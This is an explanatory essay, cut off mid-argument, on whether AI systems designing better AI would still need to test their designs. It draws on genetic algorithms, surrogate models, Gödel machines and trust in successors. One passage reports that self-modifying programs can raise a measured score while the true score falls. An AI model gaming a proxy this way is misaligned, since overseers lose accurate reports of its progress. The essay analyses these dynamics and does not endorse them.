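# Would AI systems that design better AI still have to test their designs? A comparison with genetic algorithms

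## Why a new AI design has to be tested, and what a test costs

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers later described the same idea as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

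Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough scale, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The topic is no longer purely speculative. By Anthropic's own figures, cited in the paper, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

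Good did not say how the machine would determine that its new design was better. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had described the process in more detail. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a human baby, then a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. "At this stage", he wrote, science would develop explosively. He described no step before the explosion in which anyone would build the new design and find out whether it worked.

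### The argument in four steps

A candidate design here is a proposed AI system, or a proposed change to one, when nobody yet knows whether it is better than the current system. A test runs a candidate and measures how well it does. The argument that testing limits the speed of self-improvement goes as follows.

1. A designer, human or machine, proposes candidates without knowing which of them are better than the current system.
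2. Only a test settles which ones are better.
3. Tests take time and resources, and thinking does not remove that cost.
4. So repeated improvement can go no faster than testing allows.

All of this holds by construction for a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidates and makes new ones by randomly changing and combining the best. It is an open question whether it also holds for a very intelligent designer, which would do much more than make random changes.

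Several recent authors think that even a very intelligent system would have to run experiments. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists this among the limits of intelligence itself, writing that even an optimal reasoner "would need to perform experiments to gain knowledge". Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the fullest case, arguing that a smarter system picks better hypotheses but waits just as long as anyone else for the result of each experiment. His main concern is physical science, where a drug trial takes years. He grants that experiments in purely digital domains can run at the speed of computers, and AI design is mostly digital. Support for premise 3 in the case of AI therefore has to come from what AI experiments cost.

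Premise 1 fits the way people build self-improving systems today. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that "better" everywhere has meaning only relative to an evaluator, its term for anything that assigns a candidate a quality score. It cites Huang and colleagues, who found earlier that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse by trying. Almost every new system in the survey that criticises and revises its own output relies on an external signal, such as the result of running a program. This evidence is about present models. A far better designer might be much less uncertain about its own proposals, and the argument would weaken accordingly.

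### What counts as a test

The most direct test is a full run, in which researchers train the whole proposed system and measure it on the tasks that matter. A simulation also counts if the candidate itself runs inside it, as when a robot's control program operates a simulated arm. A small-scale run counts too. In that case, researchers train a miniature version and use its result to guess how the full version would do.

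That guess can be wrong. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural nets may be very misleading when the nets have too few components, a problem Fairthorne compared to the scale effect in mechanical engineering. Chan and colleagues described much the same uncertainty in 2026. They wrote that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

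Testing a design means running it, so a proof or prediction that the design is better is not a test, though either might make one unnecessary. Routine checks on the code don't count either. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improvement in robotics, holds that passing these checks establishes that a candidate update can be tested, while evidence of its effect on the task still has to come from running it.

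### Being better and being known to be better

A new design is better or worse than the current one before anyone tests it, but finding out which is a separate task. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates how a successor system differs from how reliably the selection process identifies an improvement. One of its examples is AIDE², in which an outer AI program improves a research agent. The developers of AIDE² reported a series of better agents, but noted that they had not decisively shown that the outer program has an advantage over a strong baseline, though it may well have one.

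A designer could adopt every candidate untested and hope that the good ones outweigh the bad. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in eight makes a system 4% better and each of the other seven makes it 1% worse. Adopting all eight makes the system about 3% worse, while testing them and keeping only the good one makes it 4% better. If instead seven in eight are good, adopting all eight untested gains about 27%, and testing adds only one percentage point, by excluding the bad candidate. So premise 2 matters most where improvements are rare or where a single bad change does serious damage. A designer whose proposals nearly always worked could reasonably skip many tests.

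Testing also yields incomplete knowledge. An experiment can accept a hypothesis, reject it or leave it undetermined, as Luuk notes, and every verdict depends on a stated tolerance. A test result is a score on some measure, and that measure can diverge from what the designer wanted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a mathematical study of programs that propose changes to themselves, shows that accepted changes can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls.

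### The time per improvement

How much testing slows things down depends on four quantities, and a simple formula relates them:

> time per improvement = design time + (tests per success × time per test) / tests run at once
>
> where tests per success = 1 / hit rate

The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that turn out to be improvements. If it is one in eight, a designer needs eight tests on average to find an improvement.

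Suppose a team spends two days designing a batch of candidates. Its hit rate is one in eight, each test takes a day and it has one machine. Testing then takes eight days and the whole cycle takes ten. Now give the team a designer that thinks instantly. The two days vanish, the eight remain, and the cycle speeds up by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25. No amount of further intelligence helps if the only thing it does is shorten the thinking. Anything more has to come from a higher hit rate, cheaper tests or more machines:

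| Change | Design (days) | Testing (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Also a hit rate of one in four | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Also half-day tests | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Also a second machine | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If thinking took no time, a cycle would speed up by a factor of one divided by the share of the cycle spent on testing. The speedup is 1.25 times when testing takes 80% of the cycle and 10 times when it takes 10%. That share differs from one kind of AI research to another, so the speedup can vary widely.

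Two of the formula's simplifying assumptions matter. The first is that the team finishes designing before it starts testing. A team that designs its next batch while the current one runs already has an eight-day cycle, so designing instantly wouldn't shorten it, unless the designs depend on the latest results and the team has to wait for those before designing. The second is that doubling the number of machines always halves the testing time, which fails when there are many machines. With eight machines and a hit rate of one in eight, the formula gives one day of testing. But some batches of eight contain no improvement, and if each candidate has an independent one-in-eight chance, the average is about a day and a half. Eighty machines would bring the average very close to one day, and no number of machines would bring it lower than that, because the team still has to wait for one test to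 finish.

The hit rate is where intelligence has most to contribute. Luuk models this with a designer who picks the best available candidate with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the candidates are improvements. The hit rate is then

> hit rate = *β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If a tenth of the pool is good, a designer with *β* = 0.1 has a hit rate of 19% and needs a little over five tests per success, while one with *β* = 0.9 has a hit rate of 91% and needs about 1.1. Good candidates are usually rarer than that, and as *r* falls towards zero, the ratio of the two hit rates rises towards 0.9/0.1, or nine. In Luuk's simulations of an artificial search problem, the stronger designer finished 1.8 to 8.9 times faster, depending on the scenario. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each took one,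 though the two search problems also differed in other ways.

These simulations don't establish premise 3, because Luuk fixed the time per test in advance and made it independent of intelligence. They show that, if he is right about that, choosing candidates better removes wasted tests but doesn't shorten the successful ones. The model doesn't cover a designer clever enough to invent a faster test.

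### Three ways out

An AI designer could avoid the limit by proving that a design is better, predicting the test result, or making the test take almost no time or compute.

Proving that a design is an improvement would remove the testing term from the formula. However, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to argue that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. The paper instead judges only the behaviour that appears in a simulation of limited length, which amounts to testing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* has a related result that when a program's proposals can refer to themselves, no check that is certain to finish can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. Both results concern procedures that must work for every possible change. They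 don't rule out proving that a particular change is an improvement, and a designer might look only for changes that can be proved in this way.

A designer that can roughly predict which candidates will fail can discard them early, so a larger share of its tests succeed and it needs fewer of them. If it could predict every result with confidence, it would need no tests. Current AI systems have some ability to make rough predictions. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work.

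The possibility of cheap tests is a direct objection to premise 3. Luuk observes that if evaluation were fast and cheap enough, massive trial and error would work best and intelligence would add little, since a designer could try everything. Parts of AI research already look like this. A change to the software around a model, such as its instructions or tools, may take only seconds or minutes to try. But a change to how developers train a large model from scratch may take a long and expensive training run to evaluate.

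### Why the speed of an explosion depends on this

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as a loop in which better AI systems serve as a larger and faster research workforce that builds still better systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of top researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single leading developer would have enough computing power for the equivalent of millions.

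That workforce would reduce design time to almost nothing. Its effect on the rest of the formula is much less clear, and two of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss come from testing. Experiments need computing power, and the millions of artificial researchers would need it too. Some experiments also take a long time regardless of spending. The longest training runs can currently last three months or more. If every step in a series of improvements built on the last and needed such a run, the series could advance at most about four times a year, however quickly its designers thought. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

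Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one full round of improvement takes. It ranges from seconds for the software around a model, to months for its main training, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays fixed. He also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero, and in his models a lower limit rules out the most extreme kind of explosive growth. Progress could still be very fast under such a limit. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would deliver as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

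## 1948 to 1997: genetic algorithms and the cost of scoring every candidate

By 1948 Alan Turing was describing evolution as a search for good combinations of genes, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he applied the comparison to building an intelligent machine. He wanted a computer that could pass as human in written conversation, and he thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it.

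Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. But he hoped it would be faster than evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages", he wrote, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter could also do better than random mutation, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

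This last point is about the hit rate. Turing's experimenter makes better proposals than evolution does and so needs fewer of them, but still has to try each one. Each trial means educating a machine, which Turing assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, which is a reason to doubt that the experimenter could always trace causes.

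### Random search, systematic search and knowledge

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He compared two ways of searching, using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search tries 51, then 52, and so on, while a random search picks numbers until one works. Random search needs no record of past attempts but may repeat some of them. Systematic search may have to get through an enormous stretch with no solutions. Turing thought random search was probably better for learning, because he expected many different behaviours to satisfy a teacher. He added that systematic search isn't possible in evolution, since there is no way to keep track of the genetic combinations already tried.

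The puzzle has only one solution, 81. The systematic searcher reaches it on the 31st attempt, and a random searcher who may repeat numbers needs 149 attempts on average. But anyone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven numbers to try, and 81 is the second. A number and the sum of its digits also leave the same remainder when divided by nine, which rules out every square in the range except 81 and 100. Knowledge of the problem alone therefore raises the hit rate from 1 in 149 to 1 in 2 before the searcher has tried anything, a far bigger gain than either search method has over the other.

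### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland developed the theory of genetic algorithms in the 1970s. A basic genetic algorithm uses almost no knowledge of the problem. It needs a way to write down each candidate, often as a string of bits, and a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score.

Suppose each candidate is a string of eight bits, where each bit is one design choice. The fitness function counts how many choices are right. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let the right choice always be 1, though the algorithm makes no use of that fact. A run starts with random candidates, here four of them:

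| Candidate | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1011 0010 | 4 |
| B | 0100 1000 | 2 |
| C | 1100 1101 | 5 |
| D | 0010 0101 | 3 |

After scoring comes selection. This version keeps the two best, A and C, as parents. (Many versions pick parents at random with better odds for high scorers, which keeps more variety in the population.)

Next the algorithm recombines the parents. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping the second halves gives 1011 1101, which scores 6, and 1100 0010, which scores 3. Cutting after the second bit instead gives 1000 1101, which scores 4, and 1111 0010, which scores 5.

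Finally, the algorithm mutates the children by flipping each bit with a small probability. In this example, it flips the seventh bit of the first child, which raises that child's score to 7, and the first bit of the last child, which lowers its score to 4. The new generation scores 7, 3, 4 and 4. The average has risen from 3.5 to 4.5 and the best score from 5 to 7.

The algorithm has to test the children to get the scores shown above. The first two children came from the same parents and the same cut, but one scored better than both parents and the other scored worse than both. Nothing in the procedure shows in advance which child will score better, and the same is true of the two mutations.

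The hit rate also falls as the candidates improve. If four of the eight bits are wrong, a random flip has an even chance of fixing one, but if only one bit is wrong, the chance is one in eight. A simpler search might start with a 100-bit string that is half right, flip one random bit at a time and keep every flip that helps. On average, its first improvement takes two tests, its last takes 100, and the whole search takes about 450.

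### What 5,000 tests cost

Real runs use much larger populations than four, typically hundreds or thousands of candidates. A modest run with 100 candidates over 50 generations needs 5,000 tests. Counting ones in a string takes a computer almost no time, so on the example above the cost would be trivial. Engineering problems are different. Jin, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, reviewed the field in 2005 and reported that a single three-dimensional simulation of airflow took over ten hours on a high-performance computer. The same 5,000 tests then cost:

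| Time per test | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| 10 hours | 5.7 years | 21 days |
| 1 day | 13.7 years | 50 days |

Buying more than 100 machines would not shorten the run, because the algorithm must score one generation before it can choose the parents of the next. But extra machines could test a larger population in the same time, which might reduce the number of generations needed.

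Some tests are noisy, meaning that the same candidate gets a different score each time. Engineers often test each candidate several times and average the scores, which can push the number of tests well above 5,000. Halving the random error this way takes four times as many tests, or 20,000 in this example. In art, music and some industrial design, there is no formula for the score, so a person has to judge every candidate, and Jin notes that people get tired. Listening to 5,000 tunes for half a minute each would take about 42 hours.

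### How much a score can convey

Each test gives a genetic algorithm a number but doesn't explain it. Turing had noticed how restrictive this is when he discussed teaching a machine by rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He added that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, and received a blow for every "no", would probably feel very sore by the end. He proposed giving the machine another channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

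Counting the possibilities gives the exact limit. A hidden string of 100 bits could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so even a perfect reasoner needs at least 100 answers to be sure of identifying the string. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, which lowers the minimum to 16 tests. If the test instead reports which bits are wrong, one test is enough. This is the most favourable case of Turing's traced cause, and it requires a more informative test but not a more intelligent designer.

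Genetic algorithms get much less out of their tests than the counting limit permits, because selection uses a score only to decide which candidates survive. Geneticists had worked out the consequences for natural selection long before. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), J. B. S. Haldane showed how many selective deaths it takes for a gene variant to spread through a whole population, and that this number does not depend on how strong the selection is. Motoo Kimura then pointed out that the number exactly equals the information gained.

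Suppose a population doubles every generation and then loses its less fit half. No variant can more than double its share in one generation, so a variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 needs at least ten generations to take over. This amounts to ten bits of information at one bit per generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general version of this bound that he first derived in 1995. If each mating pair has *N* offspring on average, then over the long term the species gains at most

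> log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

and he argues that this holds with or without sexual reproduction. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit. The formula is the logarithm of how many offspring compete for each surviving place. For a genetic algorithm that keeps its best 10 candidates out of 100, the corresponding figure is log₂(10), or 3.3 bits per generation. Over 50 generations that comes to 166 bits. So the 5,000 tests, which would take 13.7 years at a day each, would yield about 21 bytes.

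David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. As Worden describes the model, each genome has *G* bits and its fitness is the number of good bits, as in the eight-bit example. Each generation, the population doubles and then loses its less fit half. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variety, and on the order of √*G* bits if parents recombine. For *G* = 10⁸, roughly the size Worden gives for the human genome, that would be up to 10,000 bits per generation.

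Random genomes of *G* bits have *G*/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the lower half of such a population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*, which is about 40 good bits when *G* is 10,000. Recombining the survivors restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can gain a similar amount. In *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, Andrews and Salzberg generalised MacKay's models to compare genetic algorithms with random hill-climbing, which alters a single candidate and keeps the changes that help.

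MacKay's figure is consistent with the counting argument because it counts good bits, which differ from bits of information. Suppose we compare two random strings of 10,000 bits and keep the better one. The winner will have about 28 more good bits than average, scattered among the 10,000 positions, and nobody knows which they are. The comparison had only two possible outcomes, so it conveyed at most one bit of information. Worden complains that MacKay never defined his measure of information properly, and this example partly supports him. But he goes too far in calling the measure undefinable, at least for genetic algorithms, because anyone who sets up a problem like the eight-bit one can count the good bits.

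Worden's more serious objection is to the assumption that the contributions of good bits to fitness add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so he argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. An eye or a brain also needs many parts that fit together. He concludes that MacKay's result applies to no living species.

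This seems too strong. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly additive locally, among many changes with small effects, and Worden himself reports that the result still held when MacKay let pairs of genes interact. The enzyme example counts heavily against building a cell from random parts, but less against making small adjustments to a cell that already works. Worden also concedes that his 1995 mathematics was not rigorous, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* argues that Haldane's cost no longer equals the information gained once there is recombination. So the limit of about one bit per generation is well supported for populations that only mutate, but disputed for populations that recombine.

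For AI design, the important question in this dispute is whether the effects of separate changes add up. If they do, a single test of many changes gives some evidence about all of them, and good changes found in different candidates can be combined in one system. If the changes interact strongly, a high score for one combination may reveal little about any other. In the extreme case, the fitness function gives the same score to every string except the one with every bit right, so a genetic algorithm has no advantage over random guessing. Finding the right eight-bit string then takes about 128 tests on average, even if no string is tested twice, and finding the right 100-bit string takes about 6 × 10²⁹.

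A search can achieve a lot even if it gains information slowly. Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, that comes to less than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, over the past two million years, when the human brain greatly expanded. If he is right, a small amount of new design information made a very large difference to intelligence, though finding it took 80,000 generations of births and deaths.

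### Replacing tests with a surrogate model

When a full test is too expensive, engineers use proxy tests, which are cheaper tests whose results help them guess the result of the full one. Jin uses the example of a turbine blade. The most direct test puts a real blade in a wind tunnel. A cheaper one simulates the airflow with the full three-dimensional equations. Leaving out the air's viscosity and heat conduction reduces the computation needed, and under some conditions a two-dimensional calculation is enough. Every simplification creates a gap between simulation and reality. If the simulation leaves out viscosity, for instance, a blade's score won't reflect how viscosity affects it, and the search may choose a blade that performs badly in real air.

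A surrogate model goes further by predicting a candidate's score without running it. It is a formula or a neural network, fitted to the results of past tests, that takes the shape of a blade as input and returns a predicted score. A common choice is a quadratic formula, which has a constant and a term for each design variable, for its square and for each pair of variables. With *n* variables it has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 coefficients, and fitting them in the standard way takes at least that many real tests. Ten variables require 66 tests, and 100 variables require 5,151, more than in the entire genetic algorithm run that the surrogate was meant to shorten. Other surrogates can work with fewer tests, but they assume more about the problem.

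Some shortcuts are cruder. "Fitness inheritance" estimates a child's score from its parents' scores. In the eight-bit example, A scored 4 and C scored 5, so averaging them would give every child an estimate of 4.5. Before mutation, the children scored 6, 3, 4 and 5. The estimate matches their average but doesn't help in choosing among them. Another method groups similar candidates, tests one from each group and uses its score to estimate the scores of the rest.

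Jin mainly warns that an evolutionary search that scores candidates only with a surrogate is very likely to converge to a "false optimum", a candidate that is best according to the surrogate but not the real fitness function. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) had found in experiments on two benchmark problems that the search converges incorrectly if the surrogate has false optima. A later overview by Jin, Wang and colleagues describes errors as inevitable when the surrogate is trained on limited data.

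A search makes these errors worse by looking for high predictions. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true score of 50, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be about 66, but that candidate is no better than the others. The search picked it because the surrogate overestimated it the most. A genetic algorithm then breeds from that candidate and continues in the same direction. More searching without real tests can therefore make the designer more confident without improving the design.

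The remedy is to keep some real tests in the search. One way is to run real tests on a few candidates in every generation, either those with the highest predictions or a random sample. Another is to rely on the surrogate for several generations and then test a whole generation for real. Either way, the new results also go into refitting the surrogate. These schemes save different things, as the one-day tests show. Suppose that the search still needs 50 generations of 100 candidates:

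| Real tests | Number | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 5,000 | 13.7 years | 50 days |
| Ten per generation | 500 | 1.4 years | 50 days |
| Every candidate in every fifth generation | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 10 days |

Testing ten candidates per generation cuts computing by 90%, but every generation still has to wait a day for results. Testing every fifth generation uses twice as much computing as that, but takes a fifth of the time if there are enough machines. However, four generations in a row then follow the surrogate without real tests to correct its errors. Jin reports that a fixed schedule of this kind can make the search oscillate strongly when the surrogate has large errors. Later methods therefore run more real tests when the surrogate has been predicting badly and fewer when it has been predicting well. One such method worked on the design of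 two-dimensional aerodynamic shapes.

Designers can also use a surrogate only to suggest candidates, either by choosing the starting population or by guiding recombination and mutation. The algorithm would otherwise do these things at random, so even a poor surrogate usually helps, and real tests still determine which candidates survive. Jin notes that this is less likely to mislead the search but may not save many tests. Some surrogates, such as kriging, can give a margin of error with each prediction, and a search can favour candidates whose predictions are uncertain. Researchers found that this worked better, especially on problems with many separate peaks, where a search can easily get stuck on a minor one.

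How far a surrogate can raise the hit rate depends on how much past results reveal about candidates that nobody has tried.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the worst case, past results don't help a search method choose what to test next. Under the no-free-lunch theorem of 1997, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function. On that average, neither a genetic algorithm nor any cleverer method does better than random guessing.

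A small example shows why. There are four strings of two bits, and if each can score either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible tables of scores. After a searcher has tested three of the strings, exactly two tables fit the results, one in which the fourth string scores 0 and one in which it scores 1. If all 16 tables were equally likely at the start, the three tests don't help predict the fourth score, whichever three strings were tested and in whatever order. Likewise, in larger problems where every table of scores is equally likely, the scores of the tested candidates don't help predict the score of an untested one.

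The theorem shows that intelligence is useless for finding better designs, but only for someone with no reason to expect one table of scores more than another. Nearly all possible tables are patternless. For eight-bit strings that score 0 or 1, there are 2²⁵⁶ tables, and most have no description much shorter than the full list of 256 scores. Real fitness functions are rarely patternless. Slightly changing the shape of a turbine blade usually changes its performance slightly, which is why surrogates work. Turing's number puzzle had so much structure that a few lines of arithmetic eliminated all but two of the 149 candidates.

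But structure is useful only to a designer who can find it. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. Trying all 10¹⁶ numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. The program followed exact rules, but its replies might as well have been random to an observer who saw nothing else. Someone with a copy of the program could work out any reply in advance by carrying out its instructions, which amounts to running the program.

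AI design lies somewhere between the turbine blade and Turing's program. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large ones, as Chan and colleagues noted, so past tests carry information about untested designs. A designer who understood why those patterns hold might extrapolate much further. But the theorem rules out a general talent for search that works equally well on every problem. An AI designer that beats random mutation must use knowledge of how AI systems in particular behave. If that knowledge came from earlier experiments, part of the designer's advantage comes from tests that have already been run.

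## 2003 to 2016: trying to prove an improvement instead of testing it

A designer that could prove that a new design was better would not have to test it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

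Jürgen Schmidhuber had in mind a robot whose goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its whole life. Testing a new control program directly would mean running it for the rest of that life, so the robot could test only one. Schmidhuber's earlier systems avoided this limit by using partial tests. They changed themselves, measured whether they then collected reward faster, and undid the changes that had not helped. The Gödel machine would instead use "much faster proofs of predictable test outcomes" wherever it could.

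### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and may be far from optimal. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and these describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment, possibly in the form of probabilities
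- the goal, as a formula *u* that gives the value of a situation, such as the total reward the machine can expect from then until the end of its life

The machine then improves itself as follows.

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a proof line by line. An invalid line cannot get in, because the only instructions for adding lines are ones that add axioms, recorded observations or valid deductions.
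2. These programs can also write a candidate, which is a piece of code that could take over the machine.
3. The searcher compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. If they match, the candidate takes control and may overwrite everything else, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem has this form:

> *u*[*s*(*t*) with switchbit = 1, *Env*(*t*)] > *u*[*s*(*t*) with switchbit = 0, *Env*(*t*)]

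Here *s*(*t*) is the state of the machine at time *t*, *Env*(*t*) is the state of the environment, and the switchbit is a bit the machine sets to 1 to hand over control. So the theorem is that switching to the candidate at time *t* has a higher expected value than leaving the old code running.

The value of leaving the old code running includes the reward from everything it would do later, such as finding a better candidate. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 10 units of reward a day, and its proof searcher would need ten more days to find a candidate that earns 15 a day. Leaving the old code running is then worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 15 = 1,450. A candidate that earns 11 a day but deletes the proof searcher is worth only 1,100, so its target theorem is false. A candidate that earns 11 a day and keeps the proof searcher is worth 10 × 11 + 90 × 15 = 1,460, so its target theorem is true.

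Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". He means that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to produce something else. The rewrite may not be the best possible design, because the comparison covers only what the existing searcher would go on to find. He also assumes that the axioms are consistent. Even if they are, they can be wrong about the world, and then the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

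Finding a proof can also take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each of the small proof-writing programs a share of its time, and longer programs get smaller shares. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions might get a share of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. If the program needs a thousand steps, the search would take about three years on a computer that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher once it had found a suitable proof.

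The time a Gödel machine spends proving that a change is an improvement is all design time in the formula for time per improvement, and a fast enough thinker could cut it to almost nothing. If this method worked for AI design in general, it would disprove the premise that testing is the only way to find out which candidates are better.

### Where the axioms come from

The machine needs axioms about its environment, and Schmidhuber allows a wide range of them. The most general state only that the environment follows some computable probability law, while the most specific describe an environment that the machine can predict completely. Very general axioms are unlikely to be false, but they often aren't enough to prove which of two designs would earn more reward. More specific axioms can be enough, but somebody has to find out whether they are true.

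One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to look for hidden depots. Given assumptions about where depots are likely to be, a proof might show that one way of searching is better than another, but the robot can't locate the depots by logic alone.

The Gödel machine can use observations in its proofs. One of its instructions reads part of the memory, which may hold inputs from the outside world, and records the contents as a time-stamped theorem. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output, and this instruction lets the machine use the result. The machine might also prove that an experiment is worth doing, and rewrite itself to carry it out. So a Gödel machine in an unfamiliar environment would still experiment, and its proofs would depend on the results.

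This could still save a lot of testing, because one well-established axiom can support proofs about any number of candidates. For example, engineers who have measured how long each instruction takes on a very simple processor can add up the running time of a new program without running it. The amount of testing saved depends on whether the designer's field has laws reliable and specific enough to tell good candidates from bad ones.

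### What Rice's theorem excludes

Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Rice in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it gives the right answer to every question of some kind. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't rule out the whole approach, because it can still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property.

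No algorithm can recognise every improvement, because a program's behaviour can depend on whether some other computation ever ends. Suppose a candidate first runs a program Q and, once Q has finished, behaves like an improved version of the current system. If Q never finishes, the candidate never does anything useful. An algorithm that recognised every improvement could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

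So no checker can accept every program as input, always finish and always be right. But a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful, and designers can write each candidate together with its proof or use only programs with a simple structure. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether a program answers a given question correctly within a million steps. Anyone can settle that by running the program for that many steps, although this is a way of testing it.

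Schmidhuber replied to this objection that his machine ignores any rewrite whose usefulness it can't prove, and that it handles only a limited number of events in its life, whereas Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) claims that its self-improving programs share the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee, even though no algorithm can recognise every improvement. The guarantee is consistent with that limit because it covers only rewrites the machine has proved useful. The machine therefore misses some real improvements, including those whose proofs are too long to find in time.

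### Trusting a successor

A more serious difficulty arises when the new system will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn. They found a problem now known as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived it for a design much like the Gödel machine. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and wanted to know how an AI system could safely rewrite itself.

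Their agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing. A component that the designers don't fully trust suggests other actions, each with a proof that its expected value is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. Its designers can argue that it will never do worse than the default, as long as everything provable in its logical theory, *T*, is true.

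Now suppose the agent is considering a successor of the same design that also uses *T*. The agent would like to make its designers' argument about the successor:

1. The successor will either take its default action or act on a proof in *T*. The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true. The agent needs this too, and it has to prove it within *T*.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

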